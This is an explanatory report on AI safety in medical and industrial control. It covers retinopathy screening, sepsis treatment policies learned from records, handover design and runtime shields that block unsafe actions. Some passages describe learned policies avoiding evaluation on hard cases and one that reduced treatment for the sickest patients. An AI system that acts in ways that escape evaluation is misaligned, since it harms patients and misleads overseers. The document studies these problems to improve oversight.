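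A German diabetes hospital used the system without drops, and far more patients received no result. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software rejected the images of 438 of 1,716 patients (25.5%), and that another 133 lacked a full set of photographs. Sensitivity was 90.2% among patients with a result, but 52.7% if every patient without one counted as missed. Disease was also more common among those without a result, at about 23% compared with 16%, so treating a missing result as reassuring would have been a serious mistake.

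If the hospital instead referred everyone without a result, it would send 900 patients to an eye doctor, and the system would miss only two severe cases. Nearly two-thirds of those referrals would be for missing or unreadable images. The system could still halve the number of specialist examinations, but this depends on patients attending their appointments.

Better photography can reduce the burden. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar unreadable rate of 26.1% among 875 patients, but this is not independent confirmation because the study took place at the same hospital over part of the same period. Older patients and those with small pupils or cataracts were more likely to get no result. One medical student's unreadable rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth. A newer system, AEYE-DS, needs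 only one image per eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports trials in which AEYE-DS, with retakes and, where necessary, eye drops, produced a result for over 99% of patients, with sensitivity of 92% to 93%. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

A high readable rate can also mean that a system fails to abstain when it should. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study in India, the software accepted 99.5% of eyes, while human graders found 7.3% unreadable, many of which had cataracts.

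### What to do until someone answers

A handover takes time, so the system needs a *fallback*, an action or mode to use in the meantime. For the vessel controller, stopping the feed pump is usually a good fallback because it stops the level rising. Operators can often shut down a whole plant, but shutdown has its own hazards. In a reactor whose contents give off heat, cutting all power would stop the cooling and stirring while the reaction continued. A safe shutdown therefore has to stop the feeds and heaters in the right order and keep the cooling and instruments running. The plant also has to be started up again afterwards, and the Texas City tower overflowed during a startup.

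Withholding treatment is itself a decision, so medical care has no equivalent of shutting down a plant. In the disease example, suppose the system hands over a patient with a 20% probability of disease and does nothing while it waits. If nobody responds, the expected loss is 19, compared with 4 for treating. The system's fallback should therefore be the best action it can take without help, given how long help may take.

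When an insulin pump loses its glucose sensor, continuing at the last automatic rate is risky because that rate may have been a large temporary correction. Stopping insulin becomes dangerous within hours. A preset background rate is usually safer, though a short pause may be better if the last reliable readings were falling fast. Whatever the pump does, it needs an alarm and a time limit, because a rate that is safe for an hour may not be safe overnight.

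### Why handovers fail

A handover can come too late because a person needs time to notice the alert, understand the situation and act, and the action needs time to work. At Texas City, the crew began opening the outlet half an hour before the overflow, too late to prevent it. An autonomous controller that handed over at that point would have left the crew with the same problem. Designers have to set the handover deadline by working backward from the last moment at which a person's action could still prevent harm.

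Each extra handover makes the others slower and more dangerous. Suppose cases reach a clinician at random and take six minutes each on average. In a standard queueing model, the average wait is six minutes if five cases arrive per hour and 54 minutes if nine do. If the delay raises the loss from handing over above 3.6 in the disease example, the system should stop handing over such cases and choose between its other options.

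Unreadable images can create this kind of load. In the program described in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, the share of unreadable images rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, while the share with signs of disease stayed fairly constant. Appointments for eye examinations rose from 2.6% of screenings to 9.3%. A warning that appears only in an AI tool may also go unread when staff are exhausted. In a prospective trial described by Yesil (2026) in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, exhausted emergency doctors stopped opening an accurate AI tool.

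A person who is handed a decision may defer to the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A clinician who just accepts the system's suggestion delays the decision without checking it. Asking for the clinician's judgment before showing the suggestion could help keep the two independent.

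The escalation rate in a screening clinic or in Utah's pilot of AI prescribing is the share of cases that reach a person. It doesn't measure how often that person defers to the system's mistakes instead of correcting them. A hospital could measure this by giving clinicians past cases with known outcomes, attaching wrong suggestions to some of them, and counting how many the clinicians catch.

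## Learning treatment decisions from patient records

The planners described so far need a model of how a patient or plant responds to each action. For many treatments no such model exists, so researchers try to learn a policy from records of what clinicians did and what happened next. A learning system cannot try out doses on patients, so it has to rely on these past decisions, and the records may not show the reasons for them.

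The AI Clinician, a much-debated example, recommends treatment for sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Clinicians treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the system in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

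### Building the AI Clinician

The team trained the system on records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital. They built the parts of the model as follows:

- **States.** They cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. An algorithm then grouped similar steps into 750 clusters, which became the states. Two more states stood for discharge and death.
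- **Actions.** Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 combinations.
- **Transitions.** They counted how often each action had led from one state to another, and dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
- **Rewards.** A patient who survived 90 days earned +100 and one who died earned −100, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

Komorowski and colleagues then computed the policy with the highest expected reward. Their model is an MDP rather than a POMDP because it treats the cluster as the patient's true state, although they acknowledged that the data show only part of that state.

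On records from 128 other US intensive care units, the policy's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and less fluid on average. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

### How a good treatment can look harmful

Patient records are misleading when clinicians act on information the records omit. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* therefore advises readers to ask whether the AI had access to every variable that influenced the original decisions. In sepsis treatment, for example, hospitals can't electronically record fluid lost through sweat and breath, so a system might recommend more fluid even when a clinician can see that the patient is already waterlogged (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health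 care*).

Suppose 2,000 patients have the same recorded state. Half are severely ill, which the clinicians can see at the bedside but do not record. They give the high dose to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| Severity | Dose | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Low | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Mild | High | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Severe | Low | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Severe | High | 900 | 360 | 40% |
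| Not recorded | Low | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Not recorded | High | 1,000 | 365 | 36.5% |

The high dose is better for both groups, but a learner given only the last two rows picks the low dose for everyone. It estimates that 14% of patients would die, when 30% actually would, compared with about 25% under the clinicians and 22.5% if everyone got the high dose. The error comes from *hidden confounding*, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. Two million records with the same pattern would lead to the same error and make the estimate look more precise.

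The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. If clinicians stop vasopressors once they judge that a patient is dying, the drug will look protective. For this reason, Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment appeared to have been withdrawn. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death, while clinicians had given them about 40% of the time, with a sharp drop in the last ten hours. The paper cautions that this does not show physicians were wrong. Some may have stopped too early and others may have recognized that treatment was futile, and the dose record looks the same in both cases.

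### Judging a policy without using it

The 2018 team estimated the new policy's value from the old histories by *weighted importance sampling*. Let π₀(a|s) be the probability that clinicians choose action a in state s, and π₁(a|s) the probability that the new policy does. The weight of patient i's history is a product over its steps:

wᵢ = Πₜ π₁(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ)

The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns Gᵢ, where a return is the discounted sum of rewards:

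V = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Histories count for more if the new policy would have been likelier than the clinicians to make the same decisions.

In the example above, suppose the new policy is "low dose for everyone". If the records include severity, each mild patient on the low dose gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each severe one a weight of 1/0.1. The estimated death rate is (90/0.9 + 50/0.1) / 2,000 = 30%, which is correct. Without severity, every patient on the low dose gets a weight of 2 and the estimate is 14%. The method corrects for differences between treated and untreated patients only if π₀ accounts for everything the clinicians used to choose treatments.

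It also needs old decisions that resemble the new ones. The AI Clinician always has one preferred action, so a history counts fully only if the clinicians chose that action at every step. The histories averaged about 14 steps, and the Boston validation set had 3,417 patients. If agreement at each step were independent, the number of complete matches would fall quickly:

| Agreement at each step | Histories that match throughout | Patients out of 3,417 |
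|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 782 |
| 80% | 4.4% | 150 |
| 50% | 0.006% | 0.2 |

To keep other histories from dropping out entirely, the team let the policy take its preferred action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. This barely helps, because if the 1% is split evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement typically cuts a history's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

Analysts can check for this with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw². If ten patients each have a weight of 50 and 3,400 each have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is about 11. The matching histories are also unlikely to be typical, because a patient who stays briefly and needs neither drug offers few chances for disagreement.

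### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to an odd result in the 2018 paper. In most of that paper's 500 versions of the model, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the clinicians. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that when the estimator evaluates the no-drug policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it gives more vasopressors than the clinicians do.

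The reply answers the suspicion that the AI Clinician had learned to do nothing, but it concedes that the estimator can score a policy highly even if no doctor would defend it. The weights would have corrected for the healthier sample if the states had captured severity and the data had included enough untreated sick patients.

Jeter and colleagues also objected that a policy can avoid being evaluated on hard cases by acting differently from the clinicians, since those patient histories then get almost no weight. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that little can be inferred where the policy and the clinicians disagree, whichever was right, but saw no sign that this favored their policy. The evaluation therefore leaves these disagreements largely untested, even though they are where a new policy could help or harm patients.

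Other criticisms concerned the model's four-hour time steps and its reward. Blood pressure can collapse and recover with a vasopressor within four hours. The average for that step then looks normal, and the system may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. The team accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. Jeter and colleagues also wanted the reward to give credit for restoring blood pressure as well as for survival. The team defended the reward more firmly, citing trials in which treatments improved short-term measurements but worsened survival.

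The critics had also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. It recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. As the team replied, this result came from one patient and a different model, so it is weak evidence about the AI Clinician.

To support their model, the team simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the clinicians' policy and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with the actual 22.5%. This is a weak test because it checks the model only under the policy that produced the data. The misleading records in the dosing example also exactly reproduce the death rate under the clinicians' policy.

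A system that learns from patient records can also overrate rare treatments. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarizes the concern that common treatments for very sick patients have consistently low rewards, while rarer ones may have high but noisy estimates. Suppose ten rare treatments each have a true survival rate of 70% and five recorded uses. There is an 84% chance that all five patients survived on at least one of them, and a learner that picks the highest estimate will choose such a treatment. Restricting the system to frequent actions reduces this risk. Clinicians had taken the AI Clinician's recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of its 750 states, but the action was rarer in almost a third of states.

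Both sides agreed that the system should not yet be used to treat patients. The team wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### Four hazards

Three years later, members of the team worked with safety engineers to look for specific dangerous recommendations. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards, two of too little treatment and two of too much, and searched for them in 984,269 decision points in the Boston data. Pressures in the table are in millimeters of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

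| Patient's condition | Hazardous action | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure of 55 or less, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Blood pressure of 75 or more, high central venous pressure, over 10 liters of surplus fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

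Clinicians took one of these actions at 21,489 decision points, about 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079, about 6% fewer. It did significantly better than the clinicians on three hazards, but the difference on the third hazard listed in the table was not statistically significant.

Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" actions were probably deliberate. They were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that the data probably included dying patients for whom treatment had stopped. They counted how often each policy broke four rules but did not measure whether breaking them led to worse outcomes. The clinicians may have had good reasons for breaking them that the AI lacked.

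The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous action, a figure they found by trial and error. Hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' total. If survival is worth +100 and death −100, then 30 points equals a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival, ignoring discounting. The policy will still take a hazardous action if it estimates that the benefit outweighs the penalty, and hidden confounding can make it overestimate that benefit.

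The retrained policy's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the clinicians. These figures are hard to believe as forecasts. On the original reward scale, 99.5 would mean that nearly all patients survive and 0 would mean that half die, but about 19% of the patients in the 2018 Boston data died within 90 days. The finding that improving safety reduced performance only slightly depends on these estimates.

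A deeper problem is that each hazard is a set of thresholds on recorded numbers, so a few lines of ordinary code could detect and refuse every such action. Learning should be most useful for hazards that nobody can write a rule for. Festor and colleagues mention hazards that are harder to define, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs, but did not test them.

### Harder cases, with physicians

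In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a different sepsis system on these harder cases. For each patient, the system finds 100 similar cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In records of 6,928 patients, its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). It scored 1.43 points lower than the clinicians' where the plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 points lower where many organ systems were abnormal. Neither deficit was statistically significant, but the drop from the simpler cases was significant in both groups. Severity alone did not cause such a drop.

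The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex written cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments that five experts had rated. Physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation from the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen a top-rated treatment 31.8% of the time.

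Habli and colleagues had argued that a supervising clinician must either work out the answer independently, in which case the system adds little, or accept its advice blindly. Many physicians in the experiment did something in between. When the advice was poor, they often chose a neighboring treatment, for example keeping the recommended fluid but changing the vasopressor, and these choices were top-rated much more often than choices further from the recommendation. An autonomous version of the system would not have had this correction. The experiment used cases picked for their difficulty and judged treatments by expert ratings instead of patient outcomes, so it does not show how such a system would perform on ordinary patients.

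### Timing and hidden causes

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) suggests that the four-hour steps were a more serious problem than the 2019 exchange implied. The study examined records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. Clinicians who raised the insulin after a high glucose reading typically did so within 14 minutes, so both events usually fell in the same time window. The standard method pairs each action with readings from the previous window, so the high reading appears to follow the insulin increase, as though the insulin had caused it. This reversal affected over 70% of the pairs of high readings and insulin increases.

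Frost and colleagues also trained policies on data from simulated patients with diabetes, which let them check the results by running each policy. All the policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data. Yet retrospective evaluation on data grouped into two- or four-hour windows predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. With the original timing, the predictions were reasonably accurate. The dataset included the observations the simulated clinician acted on, so the grouping caused these errors without any hidden confounding. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours and found that one and two hours worked best overall.

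Better timing does not recover what nobody recorded, but analysts can ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. The 2025 OVISS study learned when to start vasopressin, one of the vasopressors, in septic shock. Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had lower odds of dying, with an odds ratio of 0.81. A commentary, *ABC’S of AI*, discusses this result using the *E-value*. Because death is common in these patients, the square root of the odds ratio, 0.9, approximates the ratio of risks. Its inverse is R = 1.11, and the formula gives:

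E = R + √(R(R − 1)) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor associated with both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could therefore explain the whole result. These associations are weak compared with those in the dosing example, where severity made the high dose nine times as likely and death at least five times as likely.

Another approach replaces the single estimate with a range. Suppose analysts of the dosing example assume that hidden severity changes the odds of receiving the low dose by at most a factor of 2 in either direction. Each low-dose patient's weight could then be between 1.5 and 3 instead of exactly 2. Giving the highest weight to patients who died and the lowest to survivors produces an estimated death rate of 24.6% if everyone got the low dose. Reversing the weights produces 7.5%. The true rate of 30% lies outside this range because severity actually changes the odds by a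 factor of 9. Allowing for a factor of 9 widens the range to between 2% and 59%, which includes the true rate but is too wide to guide treatment. Analysts can't tell from the records which factor to assume.

Changing the learning algorithm does not remove the problem either. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* used a conservative method that penalizes poorly supported actions, but warns that this cannot remove confounding from factors such as clinicians' judgment and control of the infection's source. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) audits the policy instead. One learned policy reduced vasopressors as lactate rose, while a variant with causal safeguards did not. Such an audit can expose a policy that has learned to avoid treating the sickest patients, provided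 that clinicians already know whether the dose should rise or fall.

### Evidence at the bedside

Researchers have shown that policies learned from sepsis records can score higher than clinicians on past data, and that physicians can improve on a system's poor advice in written cases. None of the sepsis studies described here used a learned policy to treat patients, so they have not shown that doing so saves lives.

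Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned policies from existing data. Forty-five evaluated their policies only retrospectively, two used simulations, and three included a prospective trial in people, one of them on insulin delivery in diabetes. Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* (2018) that the AI Clinician's developers planned to test it in UK hospitals.

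A trial that measures survival has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%, researchers would need about 6,000 patients in each group. If clinicians could override the recommendations, the result would apply to the system and the clinicians together, and an autonomous version would need its own trial.

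## Blocking unsafe actions while the system runs

A learned policy may perform well on average and still choose a dangerous action in a situation its training data hardly covered. A shield guards against this without changing the policy. Before each step, it computes which available actions are unsafe. If the policy picks one, the shield substitutes a permitted action.

In one example, liquid flows constantly into a vessel, and the controller opens or shuts the outlet once a minute. Opening the outlet lowers the level by one step or leaves it the same, and shutting it raises the level by one step or leaves it the same. The vessel must neither overflow nor run dry.

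| Level | Opening may lead to | Shutting may lead to | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Dry, low | Low, middle | Shut |
| Middle | Low, middle | Middle, high | Open or shut |
| High | Middle, high | High, overflow | Open |

If the level is visible, the shield only needs to look up the right row. In a larger model, some states are not yet harmful, but no action in them can rule out later harm. For example, a vessel may be so full of expanding liquid that it could overflow whatever the controller does. Engineers find these states by working backward. They first remove every state in which every action could lead to harm. They then remove every state in which every action could lead to harm or to a removed state, and repeat this step until there are no more states to remove. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to lead to a remaining state.

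### Tracking what remains possible

Now suppose the level is hidden and the only sensor is a switch that reads "low" at the low level and "not low" otherwise. The shield keeps a list of the levels that are still possible. This list is the *belief support*, the set of states with a probability above zero. After action a and observation o, the old support B becomes

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }

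If the level starts at middle and the controller shuts the outlet, the level may be middle or high a minute later. A reading of "not low" rules out neither, so the support is {middle, high}.

An action is safe for a set only if it is safe for every level in the set. Three levels form seven non-empty sets, and engineers eliminate sets as they eliminated states:

1. They remove {low, high} and {low, middle, high}, because a low level requires shutting the outlet and a high level requires opening it.
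2. They look for sets in which every safe action could lead to a removed set. With a reliable switch there are none, since each reading separates the low level from the other two.
3. While the system runs, the shield permits only actions that keep the support among the five remaining sets. For {middle, high}, it permits only opening the outlet.

If the switch instead misses a low level once in 1,000 readings, the shield cannot permit any action, even if the starting level is certain. A "not low" reading no longer rules out any level. From {low, middle}, the only safe action is to shut the outlet, which could lead to {low, middle, high}. That set has already been removed, so {low, middle} is removed too, and so is {middle, high} for the same reason. The next round removes the three single levels, because every safe action from them could lead to one of those pairs, and no sets remain.

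That answer is correct, since no controller could rule out an accident with this switch. But the method would give the same answer if the switch missed half of all low levels, because it depends only on whether a probability is zero. The method is therefore useful when engineers know what can happen but not how often. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) note in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that exact models are hard to obtain, while a system's limitations are often known. Listing a transition that never happens only makes the shield more restrictive, but if the model leaves out one that can happen, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

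The method's other weakness is that the number of possible sets doubles with every extra state, since each state is either in a set or not. Twenty states form about a million sets, and 50 form about 10¹⁵. Many of these may never arise in practice, but the rest can still be too many to compute.

Carr and colleagues reduce the work of computing a shield by dividing the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computing a shield for each. Each part includes the states just across its border, so its shield can block a move into danger there. The neighboring part's shield covers the moves that follow. While the system runs, it may take an action only if the shield for every part containing a state it might be in allows that action. They prove that the combined shield prevents harm if the parts together cover every state.

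In the paper's simulations, a shield for a 257-state maze took 6,314 seconds to compute as a whole and 1,504 seconds in parts. For a 49,235-state pursuit task, computing the shield as a whole timed out, but computing it in parts took 4,601 seconds. The paper describes the improvement as two orders of magnitude, but among the tests with a stated size, the largest model solved in parts had only about five times as many states as the largest solved as a whole.

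Learning agents without a shield broke the safety rule 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterward. Agents with either kind of shield never broke it, and after training they reached the goal in 95% of runs, compared with 40% for unshielded agents. The perfect safety record supports the method but is weak evidence about real plants, where the model may be wrong.

### Taking probabilities into account

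When a system perceives its surroundings through a camera, almost any state could occasionally produce almost any reading. The belief support, which is the set of states with nonzero probability given the system's observations and actions, then excludes very few states, so other shields accept some risk.

Scarbro and colleagues built a conformal shield for a taxiing aircraft. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable for every position in a predicted set, which is meant to contain the true position at a chosen rate. An action is acceptable if the aircraft could still keep its risk of failure over the next five steps below a limit λ, assuming that it sees perfectly and acts as safely as possible from then on. They tested limits of 10% to 30%. Even for an aircraft that always sees perfectly, they prove only that the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is 96% for λ =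 10% and n = 30. In simulations, raising the rate at which the sets should contain the true position led to fewer failures but also to larger sets, so more runs ended with no permitted action.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield that uses probabilities and the history of sensor readings. The paper assumes that engineers know exactly how actions change the state but must estimate the sensor's error rates, as confidence intervals, from labeled examples. The shield tracks a range of beliefs that includes every belief consistent with those intervals. It permits an action only if its probability of being safe is at least β under every belief in the range.

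Their worked example has two states, which could be a normal and a high level. The probability of a normal level is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then gives a reading that occurs 70% to 90% of the time at a normal level and 20% to 40% of the time at a high one. Bayes' rule gives these limits for the new probability of a normal level:

- lowest: (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54
- highest: (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87

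If filling is safe only at a normal level and β is 0.6, the shield blocks filling. A filter that used the midpoint of each range would calculate 0.73 and permit filling.

Scarbro and Mangal ran each shield 200 times per setting in several simulated tasks. A run was "stuck" if the shield blocked every action. The table shows results for the taxiing aircraft and for a robot on a grid with obstacles, with each adjustable shield set to minimize failures.

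| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Belief support | Few | Nearly all | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

On the taxiway, the belief-support method had no safe sets left, as in the example of the vessel with the unreliable switch. The interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield in both tasks, but on the grid it completed only 14% of runs safely, compared with 32% for the single-belief shield. In a separate comparison on the taxiing task, the most cautious conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

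The interval shield's formal guarantee is weak over long runs. Suppose a permitted action that suits the true state keeps the system safe with probability γ. The guaranteed chance of staying safe for H steps is then (βγ)ᴴ, which is 36% for β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20. In the taxiing test at this setting, 66% of runs avoided failure.

The extra computation is not always worthwhile. When a pole-balancing system's readings almost identified the state, every usable shield completed 97% to 99% of runs safely. The interval shield was too slow to use, even though the task had only 82 states.

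### Correcting continuous controls

Pump rates and valve positions vary continuously, so a shield cannot check every possible action one by one. One alternative is a *control barrier function* h, which measures the distance from danger, for example 10 meters minus the liquid level. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly the controller may let it shrink. At each moment, a filter replaces the proposed control input with the closest one that obeys this rule.

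Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, apply the rule to a belief made up of particles. Their filter ranks the N particles by how close each has come to danger since the last measurement and enforces the rule for the safest ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the risk permitted between measurements. With 8,000 particles and δ = 1%, the filter enforces the rule for 7,921 particles and excludes the 79 in most danger. If fewer than 1% of the particles represent a full vessel with a stuck transmitter, the filter may therefore exclude all of them.

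Risk also builds up with each measurement. After M intervals between measurements, the guaranteed chance of having stayed safe is (1 − δ)ᴹ. With δ = 1% and five measurements a second, this chance falls to about 61% after ten seconds. Guaranteeing 99% over the same period would require a δ of about 0.02%, which would take about 5,000 particles. The proof also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, that some input always satisfies the rule, and that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe.

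In one simulation, a robot had to work out its position from its distance to an antenna. A simple goal-seeking controller with the filter stayed safe in 98% of runs but reached the goal in only 5%, because the robot never became sure enough of its position to pass the forbidden area. Vahs and colleagues then added a component that steered the robot toward informative measurements, and 95% of runs were both safe and successful. With that component but no filter, only 41% of runs were safe. The full system also ran on a floating robot that located itself by bumping into walls, and the filter updated 50 times a second.

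### Why permitting a small risk is harder than permitting none

When the state is visible, a shield that permits no risk makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can always do both when the permitted probability of harm is strictly between zero and one.

For example, suppose a patient is equally likely to arrive in the morning or the evening. A full dose causes severely low blood sugar 2% of the time, a reduced dose never does, and the limit on overall risk is 1%. A policy can meet the limit by giving full doses only in the morning or only in the evening, but giving them at both times raises the risk to 2%.

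A patient arrives in the morning, and the policy proposes a full dose. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the evening. If it blocks the dose, it interferes with the safe morning-only policy. If it permits the dose, it has to block full doses in the evening, which interferes with the safe evening-only policy. Engineers could avoid this problem by checking the whole policy in advance, but shields have to work with unchecked policies.

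Heck and colleagues propose three alternatives:

- An *optimistic* shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It never interferes with a safe policy, but in the example it permits full doses at both times and exceeds the limit.
- A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible. It always meets the limit, but it permits no full doses at all.
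- A *saturated* shield commits in advance to one safe choice, such as full doses only in the morning. It meets the limit and cannot permit any further policy without exceeding it.

Engineers can build toward a saturated shield from records of the policy's decisions. They add one decision at a time, calculate the worst risk the shield would then permit, and keep the addition only if that risk is within the limit. The shield can also learn from new cases, but it must update only between runs. If it updated during a run, it would permit morning doses for a morning patient and evening doses for an evening patient, so the overall risk would again be 2%.

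Heck and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone that had a 24% probability of crashing under a policy that ignored safety. With a 20% limit on crash probability, a shield that permitted no avoidable risk allowed 21% of the drone's proposed actions, while one that learned between runs allowed 54% and kept the crash probability at 16%. An older kind of shield, which compares each action with the safest one available, blocked nothing and left the probability at 24%.

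With a limit of 1%, the learning shield allowed barely more actions than the zero-risk shield for this policy. For a drone trained to be cautious, it allowed 81% of actions at the same limit, compared with 55% for the zero-risk shield. The method therefore helps most when the policy is already fairly safe. It requires a visible state and known probabilities. The impossibility result still applies to hidden states, because a fully visible state is a special case of a POMDP.

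### Switching to a trusted controller

A simpler design, called a *simplex architecture*, replaces the whole controller instead of intervening on individual actions. A complex controller runs the system while a monitor checks whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover from the current state. If recovery might soon become impossible, the monitor switches to the trusted controller. Heck and colleagues describe shielding as the counterpart of this architecture.

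Suppose a vessel overflows at 10 meters, and the trusted controller prevents this by stopping the feed and opening the outlet. The level can rise by up to 0.1 meters a minute, the monitor checks it once a minute, the valves need five minutes to take effect, and the level estimate may be up to 0.3 meters too low. The level could end up 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9 meters above the last estimate before the switch, so the monitor has to switch to the trusted controller as soon as the estimate passes 9.1 meters.

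Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller, without having to understand the complex controller, however often it is updated. But after a switch, the system loses all the benefits of the complex controller, even if only one of that controller's actions was unsafe. Engineers also need a rule for switching back, or the system may alternate rapidly between the two controllers around the threshold.

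The design works less well when an action cannot be undone. Suppose a unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's blood sugar by 50 mg/dL. If the patient is at 150 with one unit still active, their blood sugar will fall to 100. If the complex controller gives another unit, it will fall to 50, and no trusted controller can remove that insulin, even by stopping the pump. The monitor therefore has to check each dose before the pump delivers it, as a shield does.

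### How the protection fails

A shield can permit an unsafe action if its model is wrong. In the vessel table, opening the outlet never raises the level, so a shield based on this table would have permitted it at Texas City, where it did raise the level. A reading that is impossible in every state on the shield's list can expose the error. The support is then empty, and the system should switch to its fallback. But every reading may also look possible under a wrong model, so this check can miss the error.

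*The shield blocks too much.* A shield that blocks every action may prevent all failures, but it also stops the system from doing its job. In a task where a rover had to avoid running out of fuel, one of Scarbro and Mangal's shields had no failures because it got stuck in every run. Tests should therefore report how often the system completes its job as well as how often it fails. Overblocking can also lead designers to loosen the safety requirement. In one of their simulations, Vahs and colleagues lowered the required safety between measurements from 99% to 90% because otherwise the robot would not have moved.

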